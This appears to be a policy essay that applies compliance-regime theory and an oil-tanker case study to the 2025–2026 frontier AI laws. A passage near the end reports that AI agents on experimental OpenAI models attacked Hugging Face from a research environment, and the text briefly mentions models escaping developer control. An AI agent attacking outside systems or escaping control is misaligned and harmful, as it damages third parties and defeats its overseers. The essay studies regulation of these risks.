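# How compliance regimes get frontier AI developers to follow the rules

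## The parts of a compliance regime and the rules that now bind frontier developers

A compliance regime is the set of rules, information channels and responses to violations that lead regulated parties to do what the rules require. Political scientists and international lawyers developed the idea mostly by studying treaties on whaling, oil tankers, tariffs and missiles. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three US states passed laws regulating a new kind of party, the frontier developer. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which people can put to many uses, from writing code to answering medical questions. The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of companies reach. Broadly, the laws require these companies to manage the severe risks of their models and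 to be open about how they do it.

A law like that achieves nothing if the companies ignore it. It may also achieve very little if they follow it to the letter.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is conduct that matches what a rule requires, whether or not the rule caused it. Effectiveness is the degree to which a rule reduces the problem its makers had in mind. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, the legal scholar Raustiala (2000) prefers a more modest test of effectiveness, whether the rule led to observable, desired changes in behaviour, because so many other things affect the underlying problem. This is probably the only usable test for frontier AI. The harms the laws aim to prevent are rare or have never happened, so nobody can count them before and after a law takes effect.

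Whaling shows that high compliance doesn't make a treaty effective. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at about what the industry wanted to catch anyway. Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that compliance was nearly perfect, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Even that compliance record is in doubt, because Raustiala mentions later evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch figures to look compliant.

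Speed limits are the opposite case. Most traffic goes well over them, yet they seem to slow drivers down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a standard of "reasonableness", the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months. Similarly, Los Angeles failed the US Clean Air Act's ozone standard for decades, but the number of days on which it did so fell from around 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Raustiala concedes that other factors may have contributed in both places, but still thinks the law probably had some effect.

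A rule's effect depends on how far its standard differs from what people would have done without it. If a law requires developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, a company that has already published one complies without changing anything, though the law may make the framework harder to withdraw later. Measuring the law's effect therefore requires an estimate of how the company would have behaved without it. Researchers prefer to get such estimates from natural experiments, where one jurisdiction changes its rule and its neighbour doesn't. Frontier AI offers few of these because the same few companies sell the same models under all of the laws.

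### Rules, information, responses

The standard way to divide a compliance regime into parts comes from Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist who studied the oil that tankers deliberately discharge at sea. In *Regime design matters*, Mitchell (1994) argued that compliance depends on identifiable features of a regime's design. His main evidence was that tanker owners obeyed a rule about equipment far more often than tanker operators obeyed a limit on discharges, although both rules covered the same countries in the same years and both were tempting to break. He divided a regime's design into three systems.

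The rule system determines who must do what, by when, and how precisely these duties are stated. It also determines how tempted parties will be to break the rules, because what compliance costs and who pays depend on which duties are chosen and who must carry them out. The compliance information system consists of the people and procedures that collect, check and pass on information about whether parties follow the rules. The noncompliance response system covers what happens after a suspected breach, including questions, help, correction orders, penalties and exclusion from a market.

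An Illinois reporting duty shows how the three systems work together. From 2028, the state will require frontier developers to report certain serious safety incidents to it within 72 hours. The rule system specifies who must report, what they must report and by when, so officials know what to look for. The information system must then establish when the company became aware of the incident and when it reported it. That evidence may come from the company, an employee or an outsider who noticed the damage. If it shows, for example, that the company knew on Monday but didn't report until Friday, the state's Attorney General can ask for an explanation or go to court. Companies, in turn, adjust their conduct to the response they expect, and a dispute over what counted as an "incident" gives legislators a reason to rewrite the definition.

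A fault early in the chain undermines the later steps. If a rule is vague, even a diligent inspector can't determine whether a developer has broken it. If the rule is clear but the only evidence comes from the regulated party, the regime may end up relying on false reports, as happened with Soviet whaling. A regime with clear rules and good evidence can still fail if nobody acts on that evidence.

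Scholars disagree about how much that last failure matters. Abram and Antonia Chayes held that exposure itself deters much cheating, because a party that expects to be discovered expects to gain less from cheating and so holds back, whether or not a sanction would follow. Their critics answered that exposure matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. If the critics are right, laws that rely on disclosure need a credible response behind them. This dispute is part of a larger one about why parties break rules at all.

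### Why parties break rules

Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements. They acknowledge that no data could prove or refute this assumption, but they defend it as useful and plausible for three reasons. Organisations follow established rules by routine because constantly reassessing whether to comply takes time and resources. States presumably agreed to the treaty because it suited them. Officials, like other people, feel some obligation to obey the law. On this view, deliberate violation is infrequent, and most apparent breaches have more mundane causes.

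Ambiguity is one cause of noncompliance. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. The Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based defence without breaking the treaty, so it set up a legal unit inside the Defense Department to review each proposed test against an intricate set of internal rules. The lawyers applied the rules conscientiously, but the rules were classified and often depended on design features that outsiders couldn't observe. The United States would probably not have accepted the same arrangement from the Soviet Union. A developer could end up in a similar position, checking its own model in good faith against its own reading of its own framework.

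Lack of capacity is another cause of noncompliance. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of the member states had fully reported their use of these chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the data. Large changes in an industry also take years, so a party that is on its way to compliance can look like a violator if it is assessed partway through.

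If these are the causes, the remedies are to clarify the rules, settle disputes over their meaning, provide technical and financial help, and make conduct visible. Sanctions have only a small role because they are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use. Chayes and Chayes think a regime needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, as on a highway where the average driver goes ten miles an hour over the limit. They expect that level to be higher when the other parties have more to lose.

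Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, named this position the "managerial school" and attacked it. They accept that compliance with treaties is generally good and that enforcement is rare, but they reject the inference that enforcement doesn't matter. They illustrate the error with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no more in her own district, where the orchestras rehearse 75% less, than in a district that spared its music programme. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

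States choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their repertoire, and so a high compliance rate may only mean that they picked something easy. To correct for this, Downs and colleagues introduce the "depth of cooperation", which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their claim is that deeper agreements need stronger punishment, and they support it with a simple model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs. Write *c* for what a country gets in a period when both keep the agreement, *d* for what it gets in a period when it alone cheats, and *p* for what it gets in a period of punishment, when the other side's tariffs go back up. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a gain in the next period is worth today. The threat of *n* periods of punishment keeps the country honest if

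*d* − *c* ≤ (*c* − *p*)(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ⁿ).

The left side is the gain from cheating once, and the right side is the loss that follows. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so *n* must also grow. In the worked example, tariffs start at 100% and *δ* is 0.95. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut. A cut of about 37% requires the threat of permanent punishment, and no punishment can sustain a deeper one.

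The numbers depend on invented payoffs, so the historical cases are better evidence. World trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, and the same negotiations made retaliation against violators close to automatic, which fits the argument. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War fit less well, since they cut arsenals deeply with no formal provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues discount these treaties, arguing that the Soviet system was collapsing anyway. That may be true, but it also lets them set aside a case that counts against their argument. Dai, in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, reads their evidence on some other US–Soviet agreements as showing that the expectation of punishment mattered even where the text provided for none.

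Their most relevant case for frontier AI is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. The parties were rich industrial powers with excellent engineers, and they were in a race. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and so did an Italian one. Two American aircraft carriers came out at close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Some of the treaty's terms, such as "fortification", were vague, but the tonnage limit was clear and these navies knew how to measure a ship, so they couldn't blame the excess on ambiguity or lack of skill.

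### What each school predicts for a frontier developer

Most of the capacity explanation doesn't carry over from states to frontier developers, because a company with several hundred million dollars of revenue can hire the lawyers and engineers it needs. The exception is that some risks may have no reliable measurement, whatever a company spends. Ambiguity and time lags still apply, and could easily be worse than in the treaties, because developers release new models every few months and legislatures amend statutes every few years. The managerial school should therefore predict that breaches will cluster in the vaguely worded duties and in the first year or two of each law. It should also predict that companies will have an honest argument for most breaches, and that breaches will become rarer as regulators publish guidance and answer questions.

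The enforcement school argues that the race between developers changes the inequality above. If being first with a model is very valuable, a company gains more by skipping a slow safety step. A company that fears it won't survive coming second also cares less about a penalty two years away, which amounts to a lower *δ*. The school therefore predicts that companies will comply almost perfectly with rules that are easy to follow, such as publishing a document, and break rules that would delay a release, even when the wording is clear. It also predicts that companies will push for undemanding rules while laws are being drafted. According to the National Law Review's summary of the Illinois law, industry stakeholders backed it alongside AI safety advocates. The enforcement school would expect companies to back an undemanding law, but companies that sincerely wanted a good law would also have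 backed it, so their support is weak evidence for either explanation.

Only the managerial school expects noncompliance when a duty is vague but easy to carry out, and only the enforcement school expects it when a duty is clear but burdensome. Neither school entirely rejects the other's mechanism, and both can operate in the same case, since a company that has decided to evade a rule will prefer one whose text is vague. Chayes and Chayes themselves allow that evasion and good-faith interpretation often occur together. The enforcement school still looks like the better starting point for frontier developers. They have ample resources, so lack of capacity, one of the three innocent explanations, mostly doesn't apply, and time pressure makes the temptation to break the rules unusually large.

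### Treaties that bind states and laws that bind companies

Nearly all of this theory concerns treaties, and a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Only governments test nuclear weapons, so a government can comply with a test ban by not testing. But when states promise to cut sulphur dioxide by 30%, power companies and drivers have to change what they do, so each state must pass a law, write regulations, inspect and enforce. Compliance can fail at the level of the state or of those it regulates, and a state may enact everything it promised without emissions falling. The governments of the United States and West Germany apparently had both the will and the means to control exports of nuclear technology, but Iraq still found suppliers for its weapons programme in both countries. The tanker regime also had these two levels, so Mitchell's book *Intentional oil pollution at sea* (1994)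 devotes one part to changing what governments do and another to changing what the industry does.

A domestic law binds companies directly, without a treaty between states. A court can decide what a disputed word means, whereas states in a treaty dispute usually have no judge unless they agree on one. The law also doesn't need the company's consent, and Raustiala argues that this affects how to interpret compliance rates. Governments negotiate the treaty rules they will later have to follow, so they largely set their own compliance rates in advance. A domestic majority can impose a standard that the regulated minority doesn't yet meet, and regulators often respond to the resulting violations by negotiating. Low compliance is therefore less alarming under domestic law than under a treaty, and very high compliance is less reason to suspect that the rules were easy to meet.

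The frontier AI laws fit only partly on the domestic side of this contrast. They bind companies, but they leave much of the standard to each company, which writes its own safety framework and must then follow it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That defence is reasonable, but companies are still helping to set the standards they are judged by, as states do when they negotiate treaties. High compliance with these frameworks therefore calls for the same caution as high compliance with treaties.

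The other limit of a domestic law is its territory. The EU deals with this by applying its duties to companies that enter its market. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission's new powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

### The instruments as of December 2026

Four of the five main instruments are laws, and none is a treaty. The fifth, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable in *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), and the Associated Press reported the same month that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

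| Instrument | Whom it binds | From when | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Providers that offer such a model in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for those above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | California Attorney General |
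| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, chiefly those above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2027 | New York Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties for those above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements and the ban on false statements; 1 January 2028 for the rest | Illinois Attorney General |
| White House Accord | The signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Signed 29 September 2026 | Nobody with legal power to do so |

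The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). The state legislature amended the act in March, three months after the governor signed it. The Illinois dates come from the National Law Review's summary.

As of December 2026, the main duties are in force only in the EU and California, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months. On the managerial view, innocent breaches should be most common during this period. The state laws may not last in their present form. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace state rules with a single national standard.

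## What oil tanker rules showed about design and compliance

The frontier AI laws are too new to show which features of a regime lead companies to comply, but the tanker rules that Mitchell compared go back decades. He found higher compliance with the equipment rule, which is surprising because it was much more expensive to obey. His 1994 article, which Simmons and Steinberg (2006) reprinted in *International Law and International Relations*, attributed the difference to particular features of each rule's design.

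### Where the oil came from

After a tanker delivers its crude, about 0.4% of the cargo sticks to the tank walls. The empty ship needs sea water as ballast to keep it stable. Until the 1950s, crews pumped this water into some of the dirty cargo tanks and washed out the others, then dumped the oily mixture, called slops, before reaching the next port. Older tankers had mostly carried light refined products that evaporated quickly, according to the National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991), so rinsing the tanks into the sea had seemed harmless.

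An average tanker carrying crude lost 300 to 400 tons of oil a voyage. By the 1970s, tankers were releasing an estimated million tons a year into the sea. Mitchell (1995), in the teaching case *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, put this at twice the oil from accidents, but only about a quarter of oil pollution from all sources.

### Two rules for the same oil

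The original discharge rule, from 1954, limited how oily a discharge near the coast could be. Governments rewrote it in 1969. The new version took effect in 1978 and became part of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Within 50 miles of a coast, a tanker may discharge only "clean ballast", which leaves no visible trace. Farther out, it may release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. The total over a voyage in ballast may not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. For a ship that carries 100,000 tons, that is less than 7 tons of oil instead of about 400.

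Crews could meet these limits without new equipment by using load-on-top, a technique Shell had promoted. The crew collects the slops in one tank, lets the oil float up, drains the water from underneath and loads the next cargo on top of what remains. An oil company that carried its own crude could gain almost $15,000 a voyage this way. But independent transporters ran two-thirds of the fleet, and cargo owners paid them for the oil loaded, not the oil delivered. Saving oil therefore benefited the cargo owner, while dumping it cost the independent nothing, so independents were tempted to dump on every voyage.

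The equipment rule came from American distrust of discharge limits, which crews could easily break without being seen. At conferences in 1973 and 1978, the United States pressed for equipment requirements and threatened to impose its own if other countries refused. The rule covers segregated ballast tanks and crude oil washing. Segregated ballast tanks have their own piping, so ballast water never touches oil. Crude oil washing sprays the tank walls with cargo instead of sea water during delivery, so oil that would otherwise be lost as slops goes ashore with the rest of the cargo.

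Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a new tanker, almost 5% of the total, and took up space that could have held cargo. They gave the owner no economic benefit and had a net cost of about $1,500 a voyage, but crude oil washing saved about $9,000 a voyage. A new ship with both devices cost almost $8,000 more per voyage, presumably because segregated ballast leaves less waste oil for washing to recover. An owner who skipped the segregated tanks would have had a cheaper ship than its rivals, with more room for cargo. In 1978, one analyst predicted that compliance would be "negligible".

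### Who complied

The evidence on discharges is rough. Oil company surveys from 1972 to 1977 showed that the companies' own tankers discharged about three times the later limit on average. Independent tankers discharged about thirty times the limit, not much less than ships with no pollution control. The surveys ended before the limit became binding, but Mitchell infers from the trend that few tankers complied after 1978. Oil slicks, dead seabirds and admissions by representatives of the independents also point to frequent violations. The US National Academy of Sciences assumed in 1981 that half of the world's tankers were breaking the total limit, and in 1989 that 15–20% were.

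For the equipment rule, Mitchell could count ships in a commercial register. The requirement depended on when the yard had built the tanker.

| Year of construction | Equipment required | Large tankers that had it at the end of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 or earlier | Segregated tanks or crude oil washing | 94% |
| 1980–1982 | Segregated tanks | 98% |
| After 1982 | Both | 98% |

Tankers of all nations complied, including those whose governments had opposed the rule. The register covers only ships still in service in 1991, so it omits any that broke the rule for a few years and were then scrapped. The figure for older ships could therefore overstate compliance, but this matters much less for newer ones.

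High compliance doesn't prove that the treaty caused it, so Mitchell looked at each technique separately. The use of load-on-top followed the price of oil. Oil companies cut their discharges sharply after the price rises of 1973, five years before the limit was binding, while independents cut theirs far less. Money also explains part of the spread of crude oil washing. Owners of ships from before 1980 could choose between crude oil washing and segregated tanks, and they put the first on 89% of those ships and the second on only 36%. But money wasn't the only motive, because owners adopted crude oil washing even though load-on-top was a cheaper way to save oil, and independents didn't lag behind this time.

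Segregated ballast tanks (SBT) are the clearest case, because they brought owners no economic benefit but spread when the treaty required them. An analyst at the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's association, told Mitchell, "If there were not a regulatory requirement, there would not be SBT."

### Why owners obeyed the expensive rule

A tanker that makes ten trips a year for thirty years has 300 opportunities to exceed the discharge limit, but its owner has only one opportunity to order it without the right tanks, so illegal discharges are harder to monitor. To catch one, a government needed an aircraft or patrol ship in the right place. Even then, the patrol often found only a slick and couldn't tell which tanker had left it. The alternative was to check the captain's own record book, which relied on captains to incriminate themselves.

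The limit of 1/15,000 was supposed to let port inspectors detect illegal dumping, because a tanker that arrived to load with perfectly clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its slops. But tankers load in oil-exporting countries, most of which had little interest in preventing marine pollution, and a port that inspected ships became less attractive than a neighbouring port that didn't. An industry official told Mitchell that there was no record of any prosecution under the rule. Missing equipment, by contrast, was visible in any port, including those of oil-importing countries whose citizens wanted clean beaches.

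Other businesses could also stop a violation before it happened. A tanker owner needs a shipyard to build the ship, a classification society to certify it, and an insurer to cover it. Classification societies are private bodies that inspect ships against construction standards, and insurers use their findings to set premiums. Under MARPOL, a tanker also needed a pollution prevention certificate from its flag state, the country where its owner had registered it, and many flag states delegated this work to the societies. John Foxwell of Shell's shipping arm told Mitchell that tankers "cannot get insurance without certification, and can't get certification without compliance".

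The societies had their own reasons to be accurate. Their business depended on their reputation, and a ship they had wrongly passed could be held in a foreign port. They already had long checklists, so adding the new equipment to them took little extra work. The checks still took time to become reliable. Reports to the International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, show that missing or inaccurate certificates fell from 9% in 1984 to 1% in 1990.

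Finally, port states, the countries where a ship calls, could legally detain it. For discharges on the high seas, a government that found a violation had to send the evidence to the flag state, where the ship was registered, which could lose registration fees if it prosecuted. Fewer than 15% of these referrals ended in a fine. Coastal states could prosecute discharges closer to shore, but they convicted and fined less than a third of the violators they detected. The average fine never exceeded $7,000 after 1975, so a captain who was caught faced an expected fine of at most about $2,300 near the coast and $1,000 on the high seas.

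MARPOL required port states to detain ships that lacked the required equipment or bar them from port. Detention cost the operator several thousand dollars a day, and a forced refit could cost millions. Detention needed no trial, and officials could use it without seeming vindictive, whereas courts hesitated to impose fines large enough to make up for the violations nobody caught. Only a few countries detained ships, but they included important oil importers, and few owners wanted a tanker that couldn't trade there.

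Mitchell sums up the requirement as a "strategic triangle", an idea he credits to the political scientist Robert Keohane. The same party must have the incentive, the practical ability and the legal authority to act. Under the discharge limits, these were split between different parties. Exporting states could inspect tanks but didn't want to, coastal states wanted to prosecute but often couldn't, and flag states had the authority but little reason to use it. The equipment rule gave all three to insurers, classification societies and importing states. It also reassured owners who were willing to comply, because they could see that their competitors were paying for the same tanks.

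### Prevention and deterrence

The discharge limits relied on deterrence. Authorities had to detect a violation, identify the ship, win a conviction and impose a penalty large enough to deter, and failure at any step protected the violator. The equipment rule relied mainly on prevention, which Mitchell calls "coerced compliance". To break it, an owner first had to persuade a shipyard, a classification society and an insurer to go along. Deterrence was the backup for owners who succeeded. A companion article, *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (Mitchell 1994), described the result as "preventing most violations and deterring the rest".

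His evidence for prevention is that owners ordered ships with the right equipment from the start. If fear of punishment had been the main cause, some owners should have tested the rule first to find out which countries would enforce it, and compliance would then have risen after the first detentions.

This is suggestive but doesn't settle the matter, because a threat that everybody believes from the beginning would also produce no test cases. The gatekeepers acted partly out of fear of detention, which a client risked if its society certified a bad ship. Prevention by private firms therefore probably depended on the port states' power to detain ships, even though the port states seldom used it. Downs and colleagues would see support for their argument in the equipment rule, which was a deep commitment backed by a strong response. Chayes and Chayes could reply that most of the work was inspection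 and paperwork. Both readings fit the tanker record, so anyone trying to repeat the result would be unwise to leave out either the strong response or the inspection and paperwork.

### How far the comparison holds

The comparison is strong because both rules applied to the same countries at the same time, so a general change in environmental concern can't explain the gap. Compliance was also better with the equipment requirement even though it cost more to meet and had less support. Governments adopted it in 1973 by 30 votes to 7, over the opposition of major shipping and shipbuilding nations, whereas they had adopted the discharge limits unanimously.

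Captains and crews decided whether to dump oil, while owners decided which ships to buy, and owners may have had more to lose. The rules also differed in how visible violations were, the role of gatekeepers, the sanctions and the cost of enforcement, so two cases can't show how much each difference contributed or whether one alone would have been enough. The discharge limit didn't have to fail as badly as it did. Some analysts had proposed putting an observer on every tanker, which might have worked but would have been very expensive.

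The two compliance measures aren't equivalent either, because the register shows that a ship had washing equipment but not whether the crew used it. Ships with segregated tanks also have much less oily water to get rid of, so some of the apparent improvement in discharges during the 1980s may be due to the equipment rule.

American power is the main rival explanation. In *Intentional Oil Pollution*, Mitchell (1993) himself attributes the stronger regime to a change of leader, from a moderately committed Britain to a far more powerful United States with much stronger preferences. But he doubts that the United States alone could have got the whole world fleet to comply. It accounted for less than 5% of new tankers, less than 7% of registrations and less than 20% of oil imports. Owners could have fitted segregated tanks only to the ships that served American ports.

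US domestic law complicates this argument. The US Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) gave guidance on enforcing a 1978 American statute that also required segregated tanks and crude oil washing, so some owners would have needed the equipment even without MARPOL. But no country, including the United States, detained ships under the equipment rule until MARPOL came into force in 1983. American pressure most likely produced the rule, and the treaty seems to have made it enforceable by removing the objection that a port state was interfering with another country's ships.

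Mitchell concedes that the equipment may have cost more than the cleaner sea was worth, and that a cheaper rule is better whenever people will follow it well enough. Governments eased the burden by applying the 1973 version of the equipment rule only to large tankers built years later, so owners knew about the requirement before they ordered.

Shipping is also unusually easy to regulate in this way because every tanker has to enter a port, most need insurance, and a small number of shipyards and classification societies handle the fleet. Mitchell notes that efforts to protect wildlife and habitats, for example, can rarely rely on a technical device.

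### What later evidence adds

Szepes, in *MARPOL 73/78*, cites estimates that oil pollution from ships fell from about 2 million tons a year in the late 1980s to 450,000 tons by 2007, and credits MARPOL with the decline. The decline fits Mitchell's account, but the figures include accidents and can't separate the effect of the equipment rule from that of other changes in the industry.

Gatekeepers have proved less reliable than the tanker figures suggest. The OECD found that shipowners could still avoid international safety and environmental rules because flag states, port states, classification societies and insurers varied in their diligence. After the single-hulled tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, OECD members called for tighter enforcement against owners who profited from ignoring the rules, as edie's *OECD calls for clampdown on rogue ship owners* reported. Part of the problem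 is maintenance, which an owner can neglect a little every year, making it more like the discharge problem than a missing tank.

Detention has been uneven too. Knapp and Franses (2006), in *The Global View on Port State Control*, compared inspections across several regional regimes and found that the chance of detention depended mainly on the port state and how it treated deficiencies, not necessarily on the ship's age, flag, classification society or owner. An owner can therefore try to avoid strict ports, though this is expensive if the strict ports are also the rich markets.

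The system has nevertheless lasted. European states began coordinating their inspections in 1982 under an agreement now called the Paris MoU. Its inspectors detained 685 ships in 2017 and 566 in 2018, when the detention rate was 3.15%, according to SWZ Maritime. The rate rose again in 2024, but the regime issued only 15 bans in about 18,000 inspections that year, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body*. The inspections cover safety and working conditions as well as pollution, so the figures are weak evidence about tanker equipment. They do show that port states have kept using their power, mostly by detaining ships rather than banning them.

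### Propositions for other regimes

The tanker case yields several claims that evidence from any other regime could support or refute.

1. Parties will comply more with a rule that inspectors can check at any time than with a limit on repeated, fleeting conduct, even when the first costs more. A regime in which people obey the cheap limit and ignore the costly device would count against this.
2. Compliance will be higher where a violator needs the consent of outsiders who would suffer if the violation came to light. It will fall where those outsiders compete for customers by being lenient.
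3. New powers will change enforcement only if they go to somebody who already wants to use them and can do so cheaply. Giving them to a body with no interest in the problem will change very little.
4. Officials will use a moderate sanction that they can impose themselves more often than a heavier one that requires a conviction.
5. Where prevention does most of the work, violations will be rare from the start. Where deterrence does most of it, some parties will test the rule early, and compliance will improve after the first penalties.
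6. Parties in competition will comply more readily when each can see whether its rivals have paid the same cost.
7. Where a device reduces harm only if somebody operates it, installation figures will overstate the rule's effect.

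## Writing rules that developers can follow and outsiders can check

The tanker equipment rule could require a specific device because engineers already knew how to keep oil out of ballast water. No known component reliably stops a frontier AI model from helping someone build a weapon or from escaping its developer's control. Legislators have had to write rules anyway, which has meant deciding whom to cover, what to require and how precisely, and at which stage of a model's life cycle the duties begin.

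### Whom to cover

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds a revenue test to the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins to train a model above that threshold. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This roughly means the risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only large frontier developers must write a safety framework.

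Before training starts, a company knows how much computing power it plans to use, but it can learn what the model can do only by testing it. Computing power is therefore a convenient basis for a threshold, though a poor measure of danger. A company with better training methods can build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold. It can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and later fine-tuning, but it doesn't mention what was used to build the larger model in distillation. It also doesn't count the computing power a model uses while answering, which can make the model more capable.

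The revenue test spares smaller firms the paperwork, as the legislature intended, but it leaves a different gap because a model's dangers don't depend on its developer's revenue. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train the most capable model in the world without having to produce a framework. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in spring doesn't become a large developer until the following January.

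The legislature recognized that the thresholds might become outdated, noting that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. It required the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers. At present, outsiders can mostly only estimate this, because developers rarely publish their training compute and private companies don't have to publish their revenue.

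The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of severe, large-scale harm. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Designation covers some companies that a fixed threshold would miss, but makes it harder for them to predict whether they will have to comply.

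### What to demand, and how precisely

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer sort rules by when the government intervenes in a firm's work. Equipment rules apply while the firm acts and specify what it must install or do. Performance rules apply at the end and limit the results. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage and requires the firm to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and, in the stricter versions, carry out the plan.

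In food safety, for example, a meat processor must identify the points where contamination could enter, set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records showing that it stayed within the limits. An inspector can then read the records instead of testing every product.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules suit industries in which firms differ too much for one device to fit them all and the government can't easily measure results. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, since the absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence that a developer's safeguards work. The first is more doubtful, because a handful of companies train broadly similar models in broadly similar ways. Where firms are alike and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer's scheme points towards equipment rules. The better argument for management-based rules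 in AI is the pace of change, since a safeguard that fits every developer today may no longer suit any of them in two years.

They also warn that "good management" is ambiguous. Anyone can see whether a tank is there, but an inspector and a firm can argue indefinitely about whether a plan is adequate.

California nearly adopted an equipment rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to build a shutdown capability into their models and required cloud companies to check who their customers were, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter, more flexible law, with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

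SB 53 is therefore precise about procedure but loose about substance. A developer has 30 days to publish a changed framework, but it chooses its own thresholds for what counts as a dangerous capability. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including outside evaluation, security for unreleased models and risks from internal use. Describing a weak approach to outside evaluation would apparently satisfy that item.

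Companies could make more precise commitments even without a better science of AI risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, calls on OpenAI to state which threats and attackers it plans to withstand, as Anthropic's policy did. If a company names the kind of attacker it promises to withstand, testers can check that promise, which they can't do if it promises only "appropriate" security.

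The companies sometimes lobby for stricter rules. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, saying it wanted to raise "the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026). An expert told the magazine that the request might also protect OpenAI's head start by hindering competitors. The enforcement school expects companies to seek undemanding rules, so OpenAI's request is some evidence against that view, unless OpenAI expects the new rules to burden its rivals more than itself.

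### Training, internal use or release

Release is the easiest stage to regulate because everyone can see it. SB 53 requires most of its public disclosures when a developer makes a model available to others. Access given mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. For models it uses only internally, a large developer sends the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

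Events in 2026 made the earlier stages look more important. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, from inside OpenAI's research environment. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, although it had assured the public that these sessions were strictly controlled. No court has tested these claims yet. Even so, a rule that takes effect only at release would have come too late for this incident.

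OpenAI has acknowledged that a model could take harmful, misaligned actions during internal development as well as after release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's work on safeguards across all stages of training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already based its requirements partly on stage, with safeguards needed before release for a model with "High" capability and during development for one with "Critical" capability. A legislature could write the same distinction into law. But outsiders can't see a training run, so the earlier a duty begins, the more its enforcement depends on what the developer discloses.

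### How a company's document becomes a legal standard

SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but leaves the methods open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies them. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which commits signatories to writing a framework and following it.

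Any framework that covers the ten topics appears to satisfy California's law. The Code is stricter, because signatories must decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept and must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art". The Commission can therefore object that a framework is too weak, whereas California can object mainly when a company hasn't followed its own framework.

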